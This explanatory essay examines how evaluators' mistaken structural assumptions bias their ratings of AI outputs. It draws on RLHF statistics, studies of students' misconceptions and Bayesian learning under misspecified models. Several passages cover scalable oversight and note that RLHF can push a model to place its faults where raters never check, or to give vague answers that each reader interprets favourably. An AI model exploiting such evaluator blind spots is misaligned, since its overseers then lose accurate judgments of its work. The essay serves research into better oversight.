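# How evaluators' wrong structural assumptions distort judgments of AI outputs, and what corrects them

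## What does it mean to judge an AI output through a wrong structural assumption?

People judge AI outputs at almost every stage of a system's development. An evaluator is anyone who labels, ranks, checks or audits those outputs, such as a paid annotator who picks the better of two answers or a researcher who looks for hidden faults before release. Evaluators rarely have time to examine everything relevant to a verdict, so they fill the gaps with beliefs about how the system works and where it tends to fail. A false belief of this kind can bias many people's verdicts in the same direction.

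In an invented case, a structural engineer reviews an AI system's calculation of how much steel a bridge needs. The system works out the loads in four pages of difficult mathematics, then adds up three weights of 148, 267 and 385 tonnes and gets 790 instead of 800. The engineer knows that the system has solved problems that professional mathematicians could not. The engineer checks the four pages line by line, finds them correct, and signs off without checking the addition.

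The engineer has assumed that whoever can do the hard part can do the easy part, which is mostly true of people but unsafe to assume of AI systems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some of them basic arithmetic. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the wrong answers involved images, so these figures don't measure how often models make mistakes in addition. They do show that a model can succeed on hard problems and still fail easy ones. The engineer's assumption is an example of human projection, the belief that what is hard or easy for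 people is also hard or easy for an AI system, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, observed in laboratory experiments.

A structural assumption is a belief about how things are organized, such as what depends on what, which features matter, or which errors occur together. It determines how a person interprets evidence. The engineer took four correct pages as evidence that the sum was also correct. A colleague who thought the system's errors could occur anywhere would have read the same pages and still added the column to check. Education researchers have seen the same pattern in pupils, whose existing ideas about motion or heat shape what they conclude from an experiment.

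The engineer could have signed the same page for other reasons. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely one, because anyone who can follow the load calculations can add three numbers, and a lesson in addition would change nothing. A careless reviewer misses faults of any kind and does better after rest, whereas this engineer worked hard all afternoon and will skip the sum again tomorrow. If the engineer had added the column and made a slip, the error would have been random, and the next reviewer would probably not repeat it. Two engineers who agree on 800 tonnes but disagree about whether the design should spend more on its safety margin differ in values, and neither has misread the calculation.

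Salience bias is more similar to a wrong structural assumption, but it can operate without any belief behind it. It means giving a conspicuous feature, such as length or a confident tone, more weight than its relevance warrants. But an evaluator may also believe that polished writing goes with careful thought, which is a structural assumption that used to be fairly safe. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explained in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers. "But AI has broken that signal," he added. A referee who learned to review on human-written papers can therefore misjudge AI output without having become less skilled or careful, because judging substance by style worked only while the two went together.

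### Where human judgment enters AI development

Human judgment is most often recorded as a preference label. A developer shows an evaluator two or more answers to the same request, and the evaluator records which is better. A wrong assumption can lead the evaluator to choose the worse answer, and the label doesn't show why. The assumption may be about the system rather than the answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people about what an AI agent could do changed both their beliefs and the preferences they recorded.

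Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. This is the second of three stages in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes. In the first stage, developers tune a language model on example answers. In the third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The usual formula for the second stage makes the probability that evaluators prefer answer A to answer B equal to σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose A is the bridge calculation with the wrong total, B has a plainer derivation and the right total, and seven evaluators in ten skip the sum and choose A. To reproduce that 70 percent, the reward model must score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3),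 or about 0.85. The third stage then trains the language model to produce answers more like A, so the evaluators' oversight becomes part of the training goal.

Evaluators also check single answers, as when a fact-checker rules on a claim or a programmer reviews AI-written code. A wrong verdict either passes a faulty answer on to its user or rejects a good one, and it does further harm later if it is also used as training data. These checks can be hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which ranged from factual questions to plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely. Committees of three, working without AI help, reached the right verdict on 62.5 percent of the items. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks because both people and models make mistakes on them, so the figure applies to difficult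 checks rather than evaluators' ordinary work.

An audit judges whether a system has a hidden fault, or an ability its developer claims for it, rather than whether a particular answer is right. Auditors can seldom observe such a property directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster to see what it does. Researchers therefore run stand-in tests and judge how much the results show about the property itself. That judgment depends on assumptions about which tests are relevant to which behavior. If those assumptions are wrong, the conclusion can be false even when every test result is accurate, and a developer may release a system because of it.

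### Judges who know less than the system

Judging an output is harder when the system knows more than the person judging it. In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight means both the problem of rewarding a system correctly in such cases and the methods meant to let weaker judges supervise it. Most of these methods reduce a hard judgment to easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer. In open consultancy, the system picks that answer itself.

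A judge who cannot run a piece of code must infer its quality from other evidence, such as the explanation that comes with it, the system's record on other tasks, or the verdict of an AI assistant. Each inference needs a premise that connects the evidence to the code's quality. The less a judge can verify, the more the verdict depends on such premises. Most people formed these premises by dealing with other people, and the premises often fit AI systems poorly. In 2025 comments that appear in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao said that the errors in AI proofs were hard to find and then turned out to be ones no human would have made. Bowkis and colleagues call such errors alien mistakes and expect reviewers to struggle with them, even when the correction is simple.

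Scalable oversight should relieve the judge of some of this burden, since a person can often follow an argument they could not have produced. But Bowkis and colleagues note that when a method breaks a hard question into parts, some parts still require judgment, for example about how far the results of an experiment with one model apply to another. Decomposition helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and it remains unclear whether they do in safety research.

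In AI safety, this concern goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell argued that if developers train AI systems on people's answers, the quality of those answers becomes a safety question that only experiments on people can settle. They proposed staging debates between humans, because AI systems could not yet argue in natural language. They also warned that debate might correct a strong judge's biases but worsen a weak judge's.

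AISI credits that essay as the starting point for its own statement of the problem, headed "systematic human error", which also served to invite proposals to The Alignment Project, an international research fund. In the setting it describes, an AI model produces text, code or actions, and human raters express preferences about them, perhaps with help from AI assistants. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters and the assistants do, and developers use the raters' judgments to shape the model. The outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it at the time. AISI asks how to design the procedure around these limited judges so that the outputs are in fact good.

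AISI lists "idiosyncratic priors" as a source of error, alongside limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Priors are the beliefs a person holds before seeing the evidence, and they are the closest item on the list to structural assumptions. The word "idiosyncratic" is less apt, because the damaging beliefs are the ones most raters share. Beliefs that differ from one rater to the next will partly offset each other when a developer pools the ratings.

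### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

Suppose evaluators score the bridge calculation from 0 to 10, and it deserves a 4 because the total is wrong. Each evaluator's score is 4 + b + e, where b is an error that all the evaluators share and e is a random error that differs from person to person, averages zero, and has a typical size of 2 points. If none of them checks the sum, and this raises every score by 3 points, b is 3.

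One evaluator's score will be around 7, give or take 2, and the average of a hundred independent evaluators will be around 7, give or take 0.2. The expected squared distance from the true value is b² + 4/n for n evaluators. Since b² is 9 here, that comes to 13 for one person and 9.04 for a hundred, and it stays above 9 however many people are added. An error that goes in the same direction across cases or people, as b does, is a systematic error. Averaging reduces the random error but not the systematic error, so it gives a precise estimate of the wrong number, which will reassure a developer who looks only at how closely the evaluators agree.

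A majority vote can amplify either reviewers' accuracy or their errors. If each of eleven reviewers independently has a 70 percent chance of catching a fault, a majority catches it 92 percent of the time. If a shared assumption cuts each reviewer's chance to 30 percent, a majority catches it only 8 percent of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure further. Irving and Askell pointed out this property, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem.

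The reviewers in this example never confer, but their judgments can still err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that in RLHF, independent rating errors centered on the truth average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction can survive pooling even when raters work independently, and can then enter the reward model. Their paper offers a hypothesis about raters under stress and presents no new data, but the statistical argument applies to any common cause of such a shift, including a shared belief.

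Adding judges who make different errors would help more than adding judges of the same kind. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of human committees and an AI model were less correlated (0.41) than those of two AI models from different companies (0.60). But 0.41 is still well above zero, so a person and a model who agree may both be wrong.

### When quality is a matter of values

The arithmetic above needed a true value, the 4 that the calculation deserved, so it relied on AISI's premise that quality is knowable. That premise is reasonable for a bridge or a computer program, but it may not be for an answer about how to care for a dying parent. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human values are not a fixed, observable target because they vary between people and cultures, depend on context and change over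 time. (The proposal's lead author works at AISI.) Without a standard, there is no b to estimate. Two evaluators who disagree may both be right by their own values, and the average of their scores may not represent anyone's view.

The usual mathematics of RLHF can hardly account for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, observes that the basic preference model assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, so it can only count disagreement between them as noise.

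Evaluators can still be wrong about a question of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish genuine differences in values from three things that look the same in the data. An evaluator may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Another may make up a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Or the question may be ambiguous, as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency checks can expose some of these cases without an answer key. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Such checks can miss a wrong structural assumption, because a person who applies the same wrong belief to every answer may be perfectly consistent.

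Most value judgments also depend on beliefs about facts. One evaluator may prefer the more cautious of two medical answers out of a considered dislike of risk, and another because they falsely believe the drug is dangerous. Only the second would want to change the label after learning the truth. Irving and Askell suggested a similar standard, the answer people would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They expected people to keep disagreeing even then. On contested questions, an assumption therefore counts as wrong when the evaluator would give it up under those conditions and change their verdict as a result. This is much harder to establish than whether a sum comes to 800, so most experiments on evaluators' errors use tasks with a known answer.

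## How do learners' existing ideas change what they see in evidence?

When a physics lecturer drops two balls or closes a circuit, the outcome is also known, so researchers can compare it with what students say they saw. *To What Extent Is Seeing Not Believing?* (Miller, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes such a study in introductory mechanics and electricity courses at two large research universities. Earlier research had found that students learn little from demonstrations, and the team wanted to know whether students were seeing what their instructors thought they were showing.

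The researchers measured how much physics the students already knew and asked them to predict the outcome of each demonstration. They then compared the predictions with what students reported right afterwards and several weeks later. In the results, published in 2013, about one observation in five contradicted what had happened. Students who already understood the physics were more likely to observe the outcome correctly and to remember it. Learning the concept depended on a correct observation. A student who believes that heavy balls fall faster, and who reports that the heavy ball landed first, leaves the lecture with more evidence for the wrong idea.

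Well-prepared students may both observe better and learn more, so better observation may not be what causes the learning. A wrong report also doesn't always mean that the student misperceived the event. A student who looked away at the crucial moment and filled the gap with what they believed would give the same answer as one who watched closely and misread the fall, though a replay would probably help only the student who looked away.

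Students who predicted the outcome of a demonstration were roughly 20 percent more likely to observe it correctly, even when their prediction was wrong. Smith and Holmes (2017), in *Seeing the real world*, suggest a reason, though they present no new data. Students who write down a prediction have to use their own ideas and then compare them with the result. But in many teaching labs, students calculate the expected value from a textbook equation, so they can finish the exercise without confronting what they believe. The classroom may have mattered too. Miller (2015), in *Role of Pre-Course Student Characteristics on Student Learning in Interactive Teaching Environments*, reports that this work took place in classes that used Peer Instruction, a method in which students answer conceptual questions and discuss them with their neighbors.

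### Seven responses to a contrary result

A student can see a result correctly and still keep the old idea. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, used cases from the history of science and from psychology to distinguish seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theory. In one case, from a 1985 study by Champagne, Gunstone and Klopfer, a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights from a height of about a meter in front of students who believed that heavier things fall faster. The blocks appeared to land together. Two middle-school students concluded that the blocks had fallen at different rates, but that the difference was too small to see over so short a drop.

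That response is rejection. The other conclusions in the table are invented, but they concern the same two blocks.

| Response | What the student concludes | Accepts the result? | Explains it? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Nothing; the student carries on as before | No | No | No |
| Rejection | They landed at different times, but the gap was too small to see | No | Yes, as a fault in the experiment | No |
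| Exclusion | My idea is about rocks and leaves outdoors, not blocks in a classroom | Perhaps | No | No |
| Abeyance | I can't explain it now, but someone will | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpretation | They landed together because both blocks are light | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peripheral change | Weight starts to count only after a fall of several meters | Yes | Yes | In a detail |
| Theory change | Weight doesn't decide how fast the blocks fall | Yes | Yes | At its core |

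Only theory change is conceptual change, meaning that the learner replaces or reorganizes the framework. In every other row, the student still believes that heavier things fall faster. A teacher who asks only whether the blocks landed together will hear "yes" from students in several rows and won't learn which of them have changed their minds.

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, proposed eight factors that affect how a person responds to data that contradict their current theory. Three concern the person: how entrenched the current theory is, what the person thinks a good theory should do, and what else they know about the subject. Two concern the rival theory, which has to be available and either explain more than the old one or be more accurate. The last three concern the data, which are harder to dismiss when they are credible, unambiguous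 and supported by several lines of evidence.

Chinn and Brewer describe a study by Stavy that illustrates the role of ambiguity. Students who watched colorless acetone boil away resisted the conclusion that its mass was still there. Students who watched iodine boil could see the colored gas in the flask and accepted that the mass was conserved. To illustrate the role of a rival theory, Chinn and Brewer cite Burbules and Linn, who studied adolescents who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. Many of them learned the right principle by experimenting. Many others kept their theory through the experiments and gave it up only after someone told them the correct one.

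Chinn and Brewer tested entrenchment with 54 undergraduates, who read that a meteor had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some read five pages of varied evidence, while others read about a single clue, a layer of clay unusually rich in the metal iridium. All then read two findings against the meteor theory and an alternative theory that volcanoes were the cause. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who had read the five pages still rated the meteor theory above the volcano theory, by 7.2 to 4.3. Students who had read about the single clue now preferred the volcano theory, by 6.1 to 4.5. Rejecting the findings against the meteor theory was still the most common response in both groups, at 57 percent of responses in the five-page group and 54 percent in the single-clue group. Theory change made up 23 percent and 39 percent, respectively.

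A follow-up with 64 students gave less support to the list of factors. Chinn and Brewer told half the students about the volcano theory before showing them a contrary finding, but this made no difference to how they judged the finding or how much their belief in the meteor theory fell. The researchers had also written a stronger version of the finding that met every objection raised by students in a pilot study, but the new students believed it no more than the weak version. Of the 16 students who rejected the strong version, seven attacked one of its two independent lines of research and ignored the other.

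Students responded very differently to the finding depending on which theory they already favored. Six of the ten who preferred the volcano theory believed the finding and agreed that it counted against the meteor theory. Only four of the 32 firm believers in the meteor theory did. These groups are small, and students chose which theory to favor, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Few of these students can have cared much about the Cretaceous, and they had learned the theory only minutes earlier from a text of about 1,600 words, but most of them were already defending it.

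It is unclear how far a rival theory helps. Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022), a feature produced with the support of the education researcher Patrice Potvin, describes his review of 86 studies of learners who met contradictory information. Potvin regards having an alternative idea available from the start, a "plan B", as an important condition for change. Chinn and Brewer suggested that their students felt no pressing need for a theory of extinctions, and so had little use for a replacement. This explanation would reconcile the results, but they did not test it.

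Learners are sometimes right to keep a theory when a finding contradicts it. Most geologists now accept that a meteor struck, so the students who distrusted the contrary finding turned out to be right. A single result that contradicts a large body of evidence often deserves suspicion. The seven responses describe how people protect a theory, whether or not the theory is sound.

### A round Earth with an edge

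A learner can also fully believe a correct statement and fit it into a wrong framework. In a 1992 study, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked children in the first, third and fifth grades about the shape of the Earth. Many said that it was round, but also that it had an end or edge people could fall from. Most of these seemingly confused answers made sense once the researchers worked out what the child was picturing. Some children imagined a flat disc, round like a coin. Others imagined a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, or two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot.

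Chinn and Brewer treat the disc-shaped Earth as an example of peripheral change. The child accepts an adult's statement that the Earth is round but still believes the ground is flat. On a test that asked for the Earth's shape, this child would answer correctly. Finding the error requires a question with different answers for a disc and a ball, such as where you would end up if you kept walking in a straight line.

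Vosniadou's explanation is known as the framework theory. As *Changing Pre-Service Teachers’ Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* summarizes it, children arrive at school with a fairly coherent system of beliefs, built from everyday experience, that resists conflicting information. On this view, the disc is a compromise between what adults say and what the child sees every day: flat ground, and unsupported things falling down. Replacing such a system takes a long time, and old and new beliefs may coexist for part of it and can combine to produce new misconceptions.

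Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argues that beginners' intuitive knowledge consists of many small pieces rather than anything as organized as a theory. These pieces, called phenomenological primitives or p-prims, come from ordinary experience, and particular situations bring them to mind. One is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. A person asked why summers are hot may say that the Earth is closer to the sun then. They may never have held a theory of the seasons, but the question reminded them of something like standing near a fire, and they put together an answer on the spot. Their mistake is using an idea that works for fires to explain the seasons.

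The two views give different advice about correction. If a framework lies behind the errors, a person should make the same mistake across many questions and tend to interpret new facts to fit the framework. A teacher should then address the underlying assumption, and can hope that correcting it will improve many answers. If the knowledge is in pieces, answers should vary with the wording and the setting, and there may be no single belief to refute. A teacher then has to show which idea applies where, and shouldn't expect success in one setting to carry over to the next. With the falling blocks, a teacher who follows Vosniadou would try to refute the belief that heavier objects fall faster. One who follows diSessa would ask where the student got the idea, perhaps from pushing loaded carts, and work through how falling differs from being pushed.

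According to *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, studies since about 2010 have repeatedly supported the hypothesis that learning neither erases nor transforms misconceptions, and some of the evidence comes from measuring how long people take to answer. If the old idea remains alongside the new one, a person who has learned the right answer might still fall back on the old one when hurried or distracted.

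### When the evidence leaves room for interpretation

The lecture study could not separate what students saw from what they later reconstructed. *Seeing and Doing Are Not Believing* (Morphew, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) looked at this more closely in five experiments on balance. If someone on a balance beam starts to topple to the right, most people think that person should swing their arms to the left. Swinging them to the right is correct, because turning the arms one way pushes the trunk the other way.

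Morphew, Kuo and colleagues describe the procedure for the first three experiments in *Experimental Materials for Doing and Seeing are not Believing*. Participants watched two short videos of a person on a beam and said after each which way the arms had swung. Some participants, chosen at random, then had to say which way a person falling to the right would need to swing their arms. Everyone then read that the person would start to fall to the right and would recover, watched two more videos once each, and again reported the direction of the swing after each one. The third experiment used one pair of videos in which the movement was ambiguous and another in which it was clear.

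Wrong expectations distorted what people reported only when the video contained ambiguities that fitted the wrong idea, and the bias shrank as Morphew and colleagues removed the ambiguity. They suggest that ambiguity lets observers attend to the movements they expect and discount the others. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* describes a similar, older proposal by the psychologists Alloy and Tabachnik that people give too much weight to cases that agree with their earlier beliefs and too little to those that don't.

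The finding also makes it harder to recommend predictions as a general remedy. In the lecture halls, students who predicted first observed better. The balance experiments used a prediction question to bring a mistaken idea to mind before an observation, and mistaken ideas did harm when the video was unclear. A prediction may help when the result is clear enough to contradict it, and hurt when the result can be read either way. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the lecture study differed from the experiments in many other ways, including the discussion among students.

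In the fourth and fifth experiments, participants balanced on the beam themselves and then tried to recall which way their arms had moved. In the slides *Are Intuitions and Embodied Experiences for Regaining Balance Aligned?*, Mestre, Morphew and colleagues report two experiments of this design, with 110 and 114 participants. Over 80 percent held the wrong idea about balance, and about half recalled their own movement correctly, as would be expected from guessing between two directions. Asking participants about their theory before they balanced made little difference to their recall. Asking between the balancing and the recall question made recall somewhat worse, except when participants first closed their eyes and imagined themselves back on the beam. The bias seen with ambiguous videos therefore did not simply reappear in people's memory of their own actions, but performing the correct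 movement did not give them reliable evidence against their theory.

### How far do these findings apply to people who judge AI?

None of the participants in these studies was judging an AI system. Like evaluators, they interpreted evidence through beliefs they rarely examined, but the two situations differ in ways that affect what one can conclude.

A physics teacher knows that the blocks land together, and can therefore recognize a wrong observation, work out which belief produced it, and choose a demonstration that contradicts that belief. An employer who pays evaluators to find out which of two answers is better often can't do any of this. The employer can include some tasks with known answers, such as a bridge calculation with a deliberate error in the total, and correct the evaluators who miss it. But the aim is to improve judgments on tasks where nobody knows the answer. If evaluators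 hold something like Vosniadou's frameworks, correcting an assumption on the known tasks could improve their judgments on the others. If diSessa is right, they may learn to add up the columns in bridge calculations but still trust the totals in budgets.

RLHF changes a model's outputs to suit its evaluators, whereas two blocks in a classroom fall the same way whatever the class believes about them. If reviewers check derivations but never sums, training will mainly improve the derivations, and the remaining faults will increasingly be in parts that nobody checks. Training could also favor answers vague enough for each reader to find what they expected, the condition under which expectations did the most harm in the balance experiments. An error rate measured on one version of a model may therefore underestimate the rate for the next.

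Expertise could help or hurt. The students who understood the physics observed the demonstrations better, and an engineer should spot a bad load calculation more easily than a layperson. But the engineer from the earlier example understood bridges and still fell into human projection. Years of work with human colleagues had supported that belief, and Chinn and Brewer found well-supported theories the hardest to dislodge. Experts also know more reasons to dismiss a result. Training can shape observation even among scientists. *Beyond Kuhnian paradigms* suggests that a classic dispute between the ecologists Tansley, Gleason and Clements may have arisen because they perceived the same kinds of vegetation differently. Results from first-year physics students don't show which effect is stronger in a professional reviewer.

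The finding that expectations influence how people interpret unclear evidence is the safest to apply to evaluators of AI outputs. It has appeared in studies of both boiling liquids and balance beams, and it doesn't seem limited to physics or to young people. The seven responses can also serve as a list of things to look for. If a colleague points out the wrong total, the engineer may agree at once and blame a typing slip, or decide that the system makes such errors only at the end of long documents. Either way, the engineer will still leave most of the sums unchecked. A developer who records only that the engineer accepted the correction will count this as a success, as a teacher might when the child says that the Earth is round.

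Instructors choose classroom demonstrations because the results are counterintuitive, so a rate of one wrong observation in five is weak evidence of how often an evaluator misreads an ordinary AI answer. Whether it helps evaluators to predict first, or to be offered a rival theory, also needs direct testing, since the evidence on both is mixed even among students. An experimenter could give experts and novices AI outputs with known faults, some obvious and some open to interpretation, and ask a random half to write down beforehand where they expect the system to fail. Comparing the faults caught with and without a prediction would show whether predicting helped people notice faults or directed their attention to the wrong place.

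## Why can more evidence leave a wrong assumption in place?

Even someone who weighs every observation exactly as probability theory requires can keep a wrong assumption, however much evidence arrives. Whether they do depends largely on which explanations they considered possible at the start. So stubbornness may not fully explain why Chinn and Brewer's students kept theirs.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a belief in response to data:

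P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(h), is the probability a person gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods gives the odds between them after seeing the data.

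### A bad guess and a missing hypothesis

Suppose an evaluator thinks that an AI system gets either 95 or 70 percent of its answers right, and starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of 95 percent. The true rate is 70 percent. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and each wrong answer divides them by 0.30/0.05, or 6. Ten typical answers, seven right and three wrong, lower the odds to about 4 to 1. After thirty answers in the same proportion, the odds are about 167 to 1 in favor of 70 percent. Thirty answers corrected the evaluator's badly wrong prior because the true rate was one of the two the evaluator had considered.

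Suppose the evaluator considers only 95 and 85 percent, and the true rate is still 70. A hundred answers, 70 of them right, multiply the odds in favor of 85 percent over 95 by more than 80 billion. The evaluator ends up practically certain of a rate that is 15 points too high. Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses the evaluator considers, so the less wrong of the two gets nearly all of it. A set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth is called a misspecified model.

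Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where beliefs go in such a case. The answer depends on a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ, the divergence is

K(θ) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q_θ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. In the example, K is 0.072 for the 85 percent hypothesis and 0.324 for the 95 percent one.

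Berk showed that, under certain conditions, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Let Θ* be the set of hypotheses that minimize K(θ) within the model. As the number of observations n grows, the probability that a Bayesian assigns to any neighborhood of Θ* tends to 1. The conditions are, roughly, that the observations come independently from a fixed process and that the model doesn't rule out anything that can happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models.

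Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for the case of two hypotheses. After n observations, the odds of θ₂ against θ₁ are approximately

prior odds × exp(n × [K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)]).

In the example, the difference in divergence is about 0.25, so a hundred answers multiply the odds by about e²⁵. The divergences don't depend on the number of answers, so more data make the evaluator surer of the better-fitting hypothesis without improving its fit.

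Berk also showed that beliefs don't always settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone believes it comes up heads either 40 or 60 percent of the time. Both hypotheses fit equally badly, so a run of heads will push that person toward 60 percent and a run of tails will push them back. They can keep switching from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other, no matter how many times the coin is flipped.

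### One success rate for two kinds of item

Evaluators more often go wrong by assuming that one success rate applies to every item than by leaving a possible rate, such as 70 percent, off their list. Suppose a system is right on 95 percent of ordinary items and on 45 percent of items with a hidden trap, such as a load calculation that mixes two units of measurement. The evaluator considers every possible success rate r but assumes that r is the same for all items, and checks nine ordinary items for every trap.

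The share of right answers in this sample tends toward 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent. That value of r also has the smallest divergence, so a Bayesian's belief converges to it. But if users bring ordinary items and traps in equal numbers, the system will be right 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70 percent of the time.

| Items checked | Traps among them | Evaluator's 95% range for the success rate | Actual rate in use |
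|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 84 to 96% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 88.1 to 91.9% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 89.4 to 90.6% | 70% |

As with the scores for the bridge calculation, more data narrow the range but don't reduce the error, here 20 points, because the error doesn't depend on sample size. It equals the difference between the two success rates, 50 points, multiplied by the difference in the share of traps, 0.5 − 0.1.

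The larger sample contains more traps, which would help an evaluator who counted them separately. In the first hundred items, about 86 of the 90 ordinary ones are right, but only four or five of the ten traps are. An evaluator who split the results this way, and knew the mix of ordinary items and traps users would bring, could estimate accuracy for those users at close to 70 percent without checking another item. But if the evaluator records only "right" or "wrong", a uniform rate of 90 percent fits the record perfectly, so no test of fit on that record can reveal that the rate isn't uniform.

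The assumption would have done no harm if users brought one trap for every nine ordinary items. Esponda and Pouzo describe another harmless error, made by a worker whose tax rate rises with income. In their model, a worker who wrongly believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate still works the right amount, because the rate they infer is correct for the income they actually earn. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on an extra dollar works too much. Whether a false assumption does harm therefore depends on the decision that relies on it.

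### Details nobody records

An evaluator may not write down which items contained traps because they think the detail probably doesn't matter. People behave this way in a model by the economist Joshua Schwartzstein. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) applies the model to a farmer who controls many inputs, such as planting time and the distance between plants. The farmer gives each input some probability of affecting the harvest. Tracking an input takes effort, so the farmer does it only for those that seem worth it. The others vary haphazardly, and the farmer doesn't remember which value went with which harvest.

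A farmer who initially doubts that an input matters will therefore miss the evidence that it does and keep ignoring the input. Schwartzstein writes that "inattention is self-confirming". Hanna and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large even when attending to the input takes very little effort. Unlike the evaluator who left out the true rate, this farmer has a model that includes the truth, and the fields produce the data needed to find it.

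The researchers tested the model with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut up part of the last harvest and tie the pieces, called pods, to lines in the sea. Of 489 farmers, 86 percent couldn't give the size of their pods, and 87 percent wouldn't guess what size was best. Only 1 or 2 percent had no answer when asked about the distances between pods or lines.

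In trials on 117 farmers' own plots, most farmers used about the right distance between pods but not the right pod size. In one version, 65 farmers cut pods as they always had, and the researchers sorted the pods into small, medium and large. Using only the best size would have raised the typical farmer's income by an estimated 7 percent over the usual mixture and 23 percent over the worst size. With the other 52 farmers, the researchers tried a set range of pod weights, and the estimated gain from replacing the usual size with the best was 38 percent. These figures are projected from trial yields and past prices because nobody measured the farmers' later income.

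The farmers helped with the trials and could see all the raw results. Yet in the next growing cycle, the researchers found no significant effect of taking part on pod size. They then gave each farmer a table of returns by pod size on that farmer's own plot and talked it through. About two months later, pods in the trial group were about 7 grams larger relative to a control group. The original average was 106 grams.

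The 7-gram effect is only weakly significant, and it is not significant when the analysis controls for fixed differences between farmers. The change between the two follow-up surveys has stronger statistical support (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with that control). The farmers also knew they would get a summary, so they had less reason to study the raw results, and the conversation may have worked partly as advice. Still, the farmers had seen how pods of different sizes grew, and they changed their methods only after someone had sorted the results by size.

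An evaluator who has judged ten thousand items without noting which contained traps is in much the same position. Experience doesn't guarantee that people notice the right details, and Hanna and colleagues suggest that it can make them less likely to. A farmer who has learned from other crops that spacing matters and seed size doesn't may assume the same of seaweed, where both matter.

### Blaming something else

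Sometimes a person notices a contrary result but attributes it to another cause. Any prediction rests on several beliefs, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, distinguishes the central hypothesis from the auxiliary hypotheses that connect it to what people observe, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how much a failed prediction should count against each.

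Suppose someone shows the bridge engineer the wrong total. The engineer's central hypothesis, h, is that the system doesn't get simple sums wrong. The auxiliary hypothesis, a, is that the page shows exactly what the system wrote. The wrong total means that h and a can't both be true. If it tells the engineer nothing else, the new probability of h is

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)],

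where d is the wrong total and P(a | h) is the engineer's confidence in the page, given h. An engineer who was 90 percent sure of h and 95 percent sure of the page will drop to 31 percent on h. If a colleague had retyped the page, and the engineer was only 50 percent sure of it, belief in h falls no further than 82 percent. Both engineers have seen the same error and applied the rule correctly.

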